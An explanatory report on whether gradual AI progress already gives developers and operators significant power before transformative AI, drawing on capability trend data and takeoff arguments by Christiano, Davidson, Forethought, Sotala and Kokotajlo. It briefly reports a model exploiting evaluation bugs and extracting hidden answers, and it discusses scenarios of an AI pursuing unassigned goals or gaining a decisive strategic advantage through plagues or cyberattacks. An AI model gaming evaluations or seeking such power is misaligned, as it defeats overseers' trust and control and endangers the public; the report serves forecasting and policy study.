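# Whether gradual AI progress already gives developers and operators significant power before transformative AI

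## The question and its terms

The debate over early AI power concerns cases such as when a company trains a model that finds software flaws better than almost any person can, and the company alone decides who may use it. Anthropic, a leading AI company, came close to that position in 2026, when it restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

A model of this kind does not make the world economy grow noticeably faster, so it falls short of what forecasters call transformative AI. But its owner can find weaknesses in the systems of banks, ministries and rivals before those organisations do. AI forecasters and policymakers disagree about when AI gives anyone significant power, and who gets it. Some think that steady improvement already gives real power to the organisations that build and run AI systems. Others think that significant power will come only with a later and far more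 capable system, or that it will go to whoever uses AI most widely.

### Transformative AI, takeoff, developers and operators

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the evaluation non-profit METR, gave the standard growth definition of transformative AI in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines: software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output grows by roughly 2 or 3 per cent a year, so her threshold is 20 to 30 per cent. At 20 per cent growth, the economy would double in just under four years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent. The foundation Open Philanthropy had earlier used a looser definition, under which AI is transformative if it brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This covers upheavals that output figures would miss, such as a new political order, but they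 cannot be confirmed or ruled out with a statistic.

Daniel Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts, describes takeoff as AI's passage from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by length, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. In a gradual takeoff, AI has large effects before it has its largest ones. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed to recognise a gradual takeoff by whether world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Older texts call this a "slow" or "soft" takeoff, but "slow" is misleading because a takeoff can be gradual in Christiano's sense and still finish within a few years.

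Two further terms refer to events that may happen during a takeoff. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build more capable successors, and it is called full if no human takes part. The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer do much to reduce AI risk, even if the catastrophe comes later. Neither event has to coincide with a jump in economic growth.

A developer trains frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time, and holds their weights, the numerical parameters needed to run them. An operator deploys an AI system, and may be a company, an army, a government office or a criminal group. OpenAI is both. A hospital that pays for access to an OpenAI model is only an operator, and OpenAI can change the hospital's terms or cut off its access. A developer permanently gives up this control over a model when it makes the model open-weight,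 meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters. A developer can also work with unreleased models, which it uses or tests internally but has not offered to the public.

### What counts as significant power

Significant power here means the ability to bring about large effects that others cannot easily match, refuse or reverse. It often accompanies wealth, fame or legal authority but differs from all three. A rich company can buy a large effect, but so can any other buyer with as much money. A famous chief executive may get an hour with a president, but the president is free to ignore the advice. A regulator may have the legal right to forbid a dangerous product but no staff able to recognise one, while a company with no public office decides whose software gets repaired first. The threshold is well below a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder dominate the world,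 and below a major strategic advantage, which would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Four tests help to tell whether an organisation has power of this kind through AI:

1. Is the effect large?
2. Does AI capability produce it, or would money and contracts have been enough?
3. Can others match it or refuse it?
4. Can the holder direct it, or can somebody overrule the holder?

Suppose that a firm trains a model that schedules cranes and ships so well that any port using it handles twice the traffic. The firm offers the model to some ports and withholds it from others. The effect is large, since trade and jobs move to the favoured ports. It comes from AI capability, because a port that spent the same sum on cranes and dockers would come nowhere near doubling its traffic. The result of the third test depends on how long the advantage lasts. If rivals need two years to train an equal model,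 no one can match the firm during that time, and a port that refuses the service loses its ships to one that accepts. But if another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same skill, the advantage ends within weeks. The firm looks weakest on the fourth test. A government can order it to serve every port in the country on equal terms, and if the government can enforce the order, the firm has a profitable product but no say over which ports prosper. The scheduling system might also pursue a goal that the firm never gave it. The effect would then still be real, but the firm would not be directing it.

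Whether a firm passes can therefore depend on the country and change within months. Capability affects the second test directly and the third indirectly, because a developer's lead matters more when each new model can do much that the last one could not. The first thing to establish is therefore how fast models improve.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of that speed. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores had no clear meaning outside the benchmark. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

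METR's researchers first pay skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. They then let the AI system attempt every task, six times over in the current procedure. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, they fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

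p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

METR (2026) re-estimated the series in January 2026 on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. Some of its values follow, with release dates added.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
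|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

That is a ninetyfold rise in 32 months. Anything that doubles at regular intervals grows by larger amounts each time, but progress accelerates in a stronger sense if the doubling time also shrinks, as it has here. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the change comes from the new tasks, but the doubling time also fell on the older suite of 170 tasks, from 196 days to 165 and then 109.

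By spring 2026, METR's task suite could no longer reliably measure the most capable models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, the horizon is growing much faster than its long-run average but somewhat more slowly than January's doubling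 time of 89 days.

METR attaches several limits to these numbers. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. A model with that horizon can also fail at tasks of that length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human comparison is with someone new to the project, like a recent hire or a freelancer, and METR thinks that a professional who knew the code would often be quicker. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because a program must be able to check the answer.

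The measurements are least reliable for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or extracted hidden answers. The speed of the trend is better established than any single model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

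The strongest doubt is about how far the trend applies to ordinary work. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. This is fast progress, but the task length at which the agents succeed half the time is still only a few hours, far short of a working week. The length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time is shorter still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the models' favour. He calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 to 41 times higher.

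Results from METR's own new tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

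Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model in its Capabilities Index. The size of a point on the index is a convention. Epoch fits a statistical model that gives each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, choosing the values that best predict the scores. This lets Epoch compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. Epoch can also continue the series after models score near the maximum on the easier benchmarks.

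Epoch's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* list scores on its index of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The rate has been nearly constant since then. Epoch puts it at 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

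The two series are consistent. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 or 15 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the rule comes from models that appear in both series, and both series rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

Anthropic's models may be improving faster than the field as a whole. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent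 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam adds that some of the rise came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to every claim that AI improves at a constant or rising rate. Such a claim requires a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming, and no measure of AI capability has that property. The objection is sound, and it counts against confident claims that intelligence is growing exponentially. It applies less to the narrower claim that matters for power. Models released in 2026 complete long technical tasks that models released in 2023 could not begin to complete, and the gains came through successive releases rather than one great jump. The four tests concern what a model lets its holder do, so they don't need a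 scale with equal steps.

### Why present systems fall short of the growth definition

No party to this debate claims that today's systems are transformative in Cotra's sense. They remain unreliable at ordinary work. A model that fails at more than half of its developer's own three-hour research tasks cannot take over enough of the economy to make it grow by 20 per cent a year, however widely people install it. OpenAI itself describes humans as still central to AI development. World output still grows by a few per cent a year, but this is weaker evidence, because Cotra's definition assumes that people already use the software wherever it would be profitable, and slow adoption could hide much of its potential effect.

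Even the most alarmed forecasters are warning about the future. In November 2026, Mother Jones collected their warnings in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Cotra wrote that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones notes that timelines of a few months are outliers even among people who share these fears.

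Four views differ on who holds power before transformative AI. The first is that AI's effects build up gradually, so power grows along with visible changes in the economy. The second is that even a modest technical lead can give its holder outsized power well before growth statistics change. The third is that decisive power comes only with a leap in capability, and that until then developers have an ordinary commercial advantage. The fourth is that diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use, matters more than invention, so power will go to the firms and states that adopt AI most widely and use it best.

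## The view that AI's effects build up before transformation

Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 blog essay. He thought that he and the many people in AI safety who expected a fast takeoff disagreed mainly about the years before anyone builds a superintelligent system. They imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, while he imagined one that weaker AI systems had already radically changed. Companies, armies and governments would already be living with powerful AI by then.

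### Worse versions come first

The argument runs as follows:

1. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so people build it earlier.
2. Many groups compete over any technology that promises large returns, so somebody puts the worse version to use as soon as it pays.
3. AI slightly worse than the most powerful kind would have almost as large an effect on the world.
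4. Merely very powerful AI therefore changes the world before incredibly powerful AI exists.

Christiano illustrates this with growth rates. Before anyone has AI that makes world output grow by 100 per cent a year, somebody will have AI that makes it grow by perhaps 50 per cent. He expects the gap to last years, rather than months or decades.

Competition matters because a worse version of AI has no effect on the world until it leaves the laboratory. Christiano argues that most progress comes in small steps in fields where many people spend heavily. A small group sometimes overtakes everyone with a method the rest had ignored, but such cases account for a minority of technological progress. A critic can answer that transformative AI might come from such a neglected method, even if many people work on AI as a whole. Christiano's claim allows for that exception because it is about what usually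 happens.

The most contested claim is that slightly worse AI has almost as much effect. In the wording that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated, slightly worse AI would make growth "(almost) as fast" and military capabilities "(almost) as great". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that a system can contain nearly all of its successor's technology and have almost none of the successor's impact.

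Christiano considers the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost no technology. If AI passes through a similar stage, it will be of little use until shortly before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that the ability to do science came later in humans as a side effect. Companies train AI to be useful at every stage, so he expects its usefulness to rise steadily. Since 2023, developers have found paying customers for a long series of imperfect models, which fits his expectation but doesn't rule out a threshold that no model has reached yet.

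Nuclear weapons are the largest exception Christiano accepts. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* traces the jump to physics, where atomic nuclei typically store about a hundred thousand times more energy by weight than chemical bonds. No material falls within the roughly thousandfold gap between the richest chemical store and the poorest nuclear one, so engineers could not approach the atomic bomb through a series of ever stronger explosives. Christiano says that a comparably strong reason to expect a jump in AI would do much to persuade him. He considered several candidates, including a secret ingredient of intelligence and a threshold of generality, and found none convincing. He answers those who expect recursive self-improvement to produce the jump by arguing that a worse AI will also improve itself, but more slowly.

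Christiano holds the view with moderate confidence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In his own comments, he gave perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance to the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky expects.

### The evidence from economic history

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. The same test applies to longer periods, so output should also double over eight years before it first doubles in two. He uses output because he thinks it is a good indicator of other large changes, including military advantages.

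Economic history mostly fits this pattern. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next four took about 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, ending in 1900. No doubling was more than three times as fast as the one before it, so the Industrial Revolution passes his test, which allows a factor of four. The acceleration later stopped. Output doubled in the 15 years to 1975 and again in the 20 years to 1995, and it has grown more slowly since.

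Kokotajlo searched a longer series for exceptions, in which the world economy doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginnings of agriculture, although it had probably never before doubled within 24,000 years.

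This is weaker support than two exceptions in twelve millennia might suggest. Both lists rely largely on estimates compiled by the economic historian Brad DeLong, and the figures for early periods are sparse. More importantly, the closest precedents for transformative AI are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and one of them appears to fail the test. Christiano has said that a takeoff fast enough to fail it would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up ten-thousandfold.

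Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* disputes a bolder reading of the same history, that growth has accelerated for thousands of years and will accelerate again. He finds that estimating a key parameter from more recent data may eliminate the prediction of ever faster growth, and that the model behind it probably exaggerates innovation's role in growth before modern times. He also thinks it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a phase transition, a single shift from one kind of growth to another. This criticism doesn't necessarily undermine Christiano's test, because the test concerns only the order of doublings. But if growth changes through rare shifts, there are very few past shifts from which to predict the next.

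### What a one-year lead is worth

The argument also suggests that a leading developer gains less power over its rivals in a gradual takeoff. In the fast scenario that Christiano rejects, growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period of 30 per cent growth. Whoever builds the decisive system can then dominate everyone else, even with a short lead, because rivals still have ordinary technology. In a gradual takeoff, rivals have last year's AI, which is already very powerful, and they can use it to defend their networks, equip their armies and speed up their own research.

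The advantage of adopting AI first depends on how fast it makes an economy grow. Suppose that two equal economies adopt the same AI one year apart. If it makes output grow by 50 per cent a year, the follower's output stays at two-thirds of the leader's, which is a modest advantage for the leader. If it makes output grow by 3,000 per cent a year, the follower has only about 3 per cent of the leader's output, and the advantage is overwhelming.

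The example also exposes a limit, which is that growth speeds up during a takeoff, so a one-year lead that gives little power early on could give a great deal near the end. The field in which a developer leads also matters. A developer that is a year ahead at finding software flaws may be able to break into systems even when their owners have a healthy economy behind them.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

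Christiano gives an order of events but few dates or durations. Tom Davidson tried to supply them in a January 2023 draft report for Open Philanthropy. He separates a capabilities takeoff, in which AI systems become more capable, from an impact takeoff, in which their effect on the world grows. He measures the capabilities takeoff as the time between AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily perform all of them, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI).

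The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give the central assumption. An AI system's capability depends on the effective compute that went into its training:

effective compute = compute × quality of algorithms

Compute here is the number of arithmetic operations. An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute, just as twice the hardware would. Davidson's median estimate was that AGI would take 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020. His best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks. He interpolates between those two points, so in his model each increase in effective compute lets AI take over more tasks.

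The gap could be much smaller than that, because the tasks in a job depend on one another and firms usually need decades to reorganise work so that a machine can do one part of it. AI that can take over a fifth of a job might then arrive only shortly before AI that can take over the whole job. The gap could also be much larger, because AI's strengths are uneven. AI does best where memory helps, where training data are plentiful and where answers are easy to check, so it might reach 20 per cent through such tasks and then stay there for years. People may have automated over 80 per cent of the cognitive work of 1700, mostly farming, with methods that brought them no closer to automating the rest.

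The model then adds feedback. AI that performs more tasks earns more money, which attracts investment in larger training runs. It also does part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. For the research itself, Davidson uses what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. A textbook version is

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^φ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, R is research effort and c is a constant. An exponent λ below 1 means that twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work. An exponent φ below 1 means that research effort has to keep growing to sustain the same percentage rate of improvement. AI can supply that growing effort.

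How much it supplies depends on the tasks that it cannot yet do. The standard formula for such bottlenecks is

R = (average of x^ρ over all research tasks)^(1/ρ)

where x is the labour, human or AI, that goes into each task. The more negative ρ is, the more the neglected tasks hold back the whole. Davidson took −0.5 from the economic settings that he thought most similar to AI research. With that value and equally weighted tasks, suppose that AI supplied unlimited labour for half the tasks and people moved over to the other half. Research effort would then rise eightfold and no further. Once AI can do every task, this ceiling disappears.

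Davidson offers a rough calculation of what might follow. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that a doubling will require a hundred times as much work by the time AGI exists, or 4 million researcher-years. But a developer that had spent four months training AGI with 10^32 operations could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of the same hardware. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million copies gives a first doubling after about two weeks, though Davidson puts it at about a month.

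Long before that stage, the effect would be modest. Davidson's conservative guess is that by the time AI can do 20 per cent of tasks in the economy, it will also do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research and make that research 1.3 times as fast. Most of the speed-up comes from freeing researchers' time, since with only four-fifths of the tasks left they can give each one 1.25 times as much attention. A more aggressive guess is that AI will do 40 per cent of the research tasks and make the research 1.8 times as fast. The gains then build on each other, and in his simulations automation cuts the time AI takes to go from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

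Davidson expected effective compute to rise at least fivefold a year during this passage, and possibly a hundredfold. With a gap of 10,000, a fivefold yearly rise gives a takeoff of almost six years and a hundredfold rise gives one of two years. His probabilities, all conditional on AGI by 2100, were these:

| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if the median requirement for AGI were about 10^31 operations |
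|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The takeoff is longer when measured in AI research because the measurement starts at 20 per cent automation, which Davidson expects AI research to reach before the wider economy does. Even if progress has no sudden jumps, he put the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year at about 15 per cent.

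The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the requirement for AGI is a hundred thousand times lower than his median, a takeoff of under a year goes from unlikely to almost 50% likely. The acceleration disappears if extra AI workers mostly duplicate one another's work, if the remaining human tasks slow everything else down, or if the model is run with its own conservative settings.

Davidson described the numbers in these forecasts as still in flux and not robust. In 2023 he thought that AI could not readily automate even 1 per cent of tasks, and his central scenario had AGI arriving in the early 2040s. It is hard to say whether the period he was forecasting has begun, because OpenAI's agents now complete many of the company's research tasks that take a few hours but still fail at more than half of them.

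A later paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimates that better software could still multiply effective compute by about a trillion. Producing more chips could multiply it by a further 100,000 or so, using energy captured on Earth. Both figures far exceed the gap of 10,000 in Davidson's model, so physical limits would be unlikely to stop a takeoff halfway. The figures are upper limits and don't provide a new estimate of how fast a takeoff would be.

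Davidson's figures on AI's impact matter as much to the question of early power as his figures on capability. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of tasks to 100 per cent in about three years, but thought that people would need about ten years to deploy it across almost all of the economy, provided that it did what they intended. New technologies spread slowly, workers resist replacement, and people hesitate to hand over decisions. Even so, he gave only about a 15 per cent chance that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive while AI was adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. He expected AI to have large economic effects before it could disempower humanity, though far smaller ones than a doubling of world output.

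He also saw a reason those effects might stay small for a while. A developer whose best model can speed up AI research may prefer to use it for that and delay selling it. The public would then see little change while the developer's capabilities grew. Christiano's argument relies on competitors using each worse version in the world, and a developer that competes mainly by building the next model faster has less reason to do so.

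### Forethought's three paths

If large changes come before transformative AI, it matters which change comes first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three hypothetical paths.

In what it calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. The world then suddenly faces superintelligent systems, which may be out of control. Roughly today's institutions have to respond, with little practice. Before the breakthrough, nobody has gained much power through AI, except perhaps the developer that makes it.

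In a turbocharged economy, AI agents take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth in many sectors, while research speeds up but still needs people. Society learns by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability. Some people become enormously rich and many others lose their jobs. An intelligence explosion begins only later, when governments may be struggling to keep up with industry and quite different groups may be in power. Forethought thinks this path could leave societies richer and better prepared, or in turmoil, with small elites making the key decisions out of public view.

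The remaining path begins with epistemics, or how people find information, form beliefs and make decisions together. AI becomes part of search, social platforms and organisations' planning tools, and it increasingly determines what people see and trust. Those who use the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large groups may find it easier to coordinate. The same systems could also mislead their users. Whoever designs and controls the systems holds part of the power on this path. That power would be hard to refuse, because it is easier to stop using a single tool than the infrastructure through which everyone else communicates.

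The order matters because each change alters the conditions in which people face the next. Early changes "could affect who has power", as Forethought puts it, as well as what tools people have and how they think about AI. If a few companies become richer than most states before anyone builds a superintelligent system, they will have more say over how people build and govern it than if AI had had little effect before then. If better forecasting and negotiating tools spread first, rival governments may be able to agree on limits that they cannot agree on now. Early winners may lose their position, but they enter the next stage with more money and information than others.

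Forethought doubts that the silent path deserves the attention it gets, because technologies rarely advance in large jumps and current systems already seem close to being able to drive important changes. This largely repeats Christiano's reasoning, so it adds little independent evidence. Forethought offers the paths as illustrations, without probabilities, and is more confident that the order of developments matters than about what the order will be. It also thinks people may be able to change the order, for instance by investing in coordination tools so that they arrive before the most dangerous systems.

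### Many holders of power

Someone who accepts this view should expect AI to confer considerable power today, well before world output speeds up, because today's models are weaker versions of later ones. A system that finds flaws in a bank's software has part of the ability that a future system might use against a whole country's networks, and somebody will use that part as soon as it is worthwhile. The argument concerns the order of events and does not establish how much power AI confers in 2026. The event that would confirm it, a doubling of world output within four years, has not happened.

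The view also implies that many organisations share this power. Several developers should have models of similar strength, and operators should be able to buy access to them or run slightly weaker open-weight models. None of them could then do much that the others couldn't, but each could still have significant power over people who lack the technology or the means to defend themselves. For example, a criminal group that uses an AI system to break into hospitals gains little advantage over other criminals with the same system, but it can still harm the hospitals.

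Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of this view. If power builds up gradually and spreads, Anthropic's earlier models should already have had much of Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws, and rival developers should match it before Anthropic can turn its lead into a lasting advantage. A large jump over every earlier model, followed by a long period in which no rival caught up, would count against the view even if the world economy kept growing at its usual rate.

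## The view that a modest lead already gives outsized power

Power can become concentrated even if AI progress is gradual, because a short lead can matter in some fields or when progress is rapid. Kaj Sotala and Daniel Kokotajlo argued between 2016 and 2019 that a takeoff without a sudden jump could still leave a single AI or project able to dominate the world. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2026 that a company only months ahead could become more powerful than governments.

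### Decisive and major strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage that allows "complete world domination". Writers who used the term usually had a hard takeoff in mind, in which an AI quickly becomes far better than people at everything, so nobody has to ask which of its abilities would let it win.

Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that a hard takeoff would be enough to give an AI a decisive advantage, but that an AI may not need one. It needs to be better at attacking in at least one field than humanity is at defending. His example is an AI that is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and production, but could be mediocre at almost everything else. It releases plagues that human defences cannot contain, then builds its own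 infrastructure with drone factories it bought legally.

The argument assumes that attack is easier than defence. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that a defender has to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Attackers also tend to benefit from new technology sooner, because laws and bureaucracy slow them down less. If so, a small edge in one field could be enough to give outsized power, and it matters less whether AI can far exceed human intelligence. But in the passage Sotala quotes, Schneier adds that society still mostly wins, because attackers cannot do enough damage to bring down the social system. He leaves open whether this will last as technology advances.

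Sotala also names two limits. An attacker that destroys the economy must be able to survive without it, so an AI that runs on electricity from human power stations has a reason to hold back. The attacker also needs weapons that spare its own side, which is why states generally avoid using engineered pandemics against their enemies. Both limits apply more to a company or a government than to an AI, because its members need food and can fall ill. A human organisation therefore gains more from a lead in weapons it can aim, such as cyberattacks.

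Sotala's 2018 post *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* defines a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", meaning a risk that could seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill at least ten million people. This is a lower bar than the older term, decisive advantage, which requires domination. The older term excluded some obvious disasters, such as an AI destroying most of humanity and itself, because that AI would never dominate anything.

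Sotala also asks whether an AI has a crucial capability, one that could cause damage on this scale, rather than whether it is superintelligent. He concentrates on cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation. According to the abstract of the book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, such capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence. How strong a capability has to be to cause such damage depends on the defences of the time, so the same model could be dangerous one year and nearly harmless a few years later. Great damage does not always require great ability either. Sotala points out that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence.

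People can also give power to an AI. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand over one function after another because it is profitable, until they depend on systems that make all the decisions. In another, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI and becomes too powerful for society to stop. The AI is formally an adviser but effectively makes the decisions. In both cases, an outsider would see an organisation with enormous power, but the organisation would fail the fourth test from the start of this report, which is whether the holder can direct the effect. Sotala's earlier post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) adds that an AI that had slowly become very powerful might still find a way to jump to far greater power.

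A major strategic advantage is the ability to destroy, which is different from being able to get one's way. A terrorist group could have one and still be unable to govern a town. A company would gain little by threatening a catastrophe that would ruin it too. The term is most useful for showing that a modest technical lead could have terrible effects even if it never let anyone rule.

### Kokotajlo's argument from industrial history

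In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo accepts the forecast of his opponent, Christiano, that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still sees at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

He first claims that a 30-year technological lead was enough to conquer the world in the industrial era. He thinks that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the combined forces of the world of 30 years earlier. Using the Elo scale from chess, he rates Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, which means it would have had roughly a 90 per cent chance of winning. Among his evidence is that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that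 fighter aircraft would be limited only by their ammunition when fighting those of 30 years earlier. He also points to colonial wars, in which small but technologically advanced countries regularly beat large empires.

A reader of the essay objected that an army moved back in time would leave its trade and supplies behind. Germany in 1939 relied on imports, including Soviet goods that tsarist Russia could not have provided. Its reserves of fuel and munitions were too small to finish conquering western Europe, and the industry of 1910 could not have made up the shortage, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have captured the resources it needed or reorganised its economy within a year or two. The reader also cited Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat even though the country's serious weapons mostly dated from a war that had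 ended in 1989.

The supply problem is harder for an AI company than for a country. A developer depends on chips, electricity and buildings that other organisations produce and protect, and a lead in software does not give it a lead in these too. Kokotajlo's history compares states with other states. A closer test of his conclusion would be whether a single company, sent back 30 years with its staff and products, could take over the world.

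He next claims that if progress runs ten times as fast as in the industrial era, three years would bring as much change as 30 years did then. At a hundred times the pace, the same change would take 0.3 years, or a little under four months. He adds that technology projects today fairly often have leads of between 0.3 and 3 years.

A project would then have to keep its lead, and Kokotajlo thinks it could do so by hoarding its discoveries. In his toy model, each project can use every public discovery as well as its own private ones. The project with the largest store of private discoveries is therefore ahead of every other project, even though the others together discover far more.

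Competitors learn of discoveries through leaks, spying and products they can copy. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to stay close to their present pace in a takeoff, because projects would still consist of people working in ordinary institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the Americans. A project also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries at once. Google's parent company, for example, kept funding its AI laboratory DeepMind, which was losing roughly a billion dollars a year when Kokotajlo wrote. England's laws failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

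In his illustration, the leading project begins a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which implies a pace 30 to 300 times that of the industrial era. He had initially assumed a pace of 10 to 100 times, which would make six months equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches his 30-year threshold.

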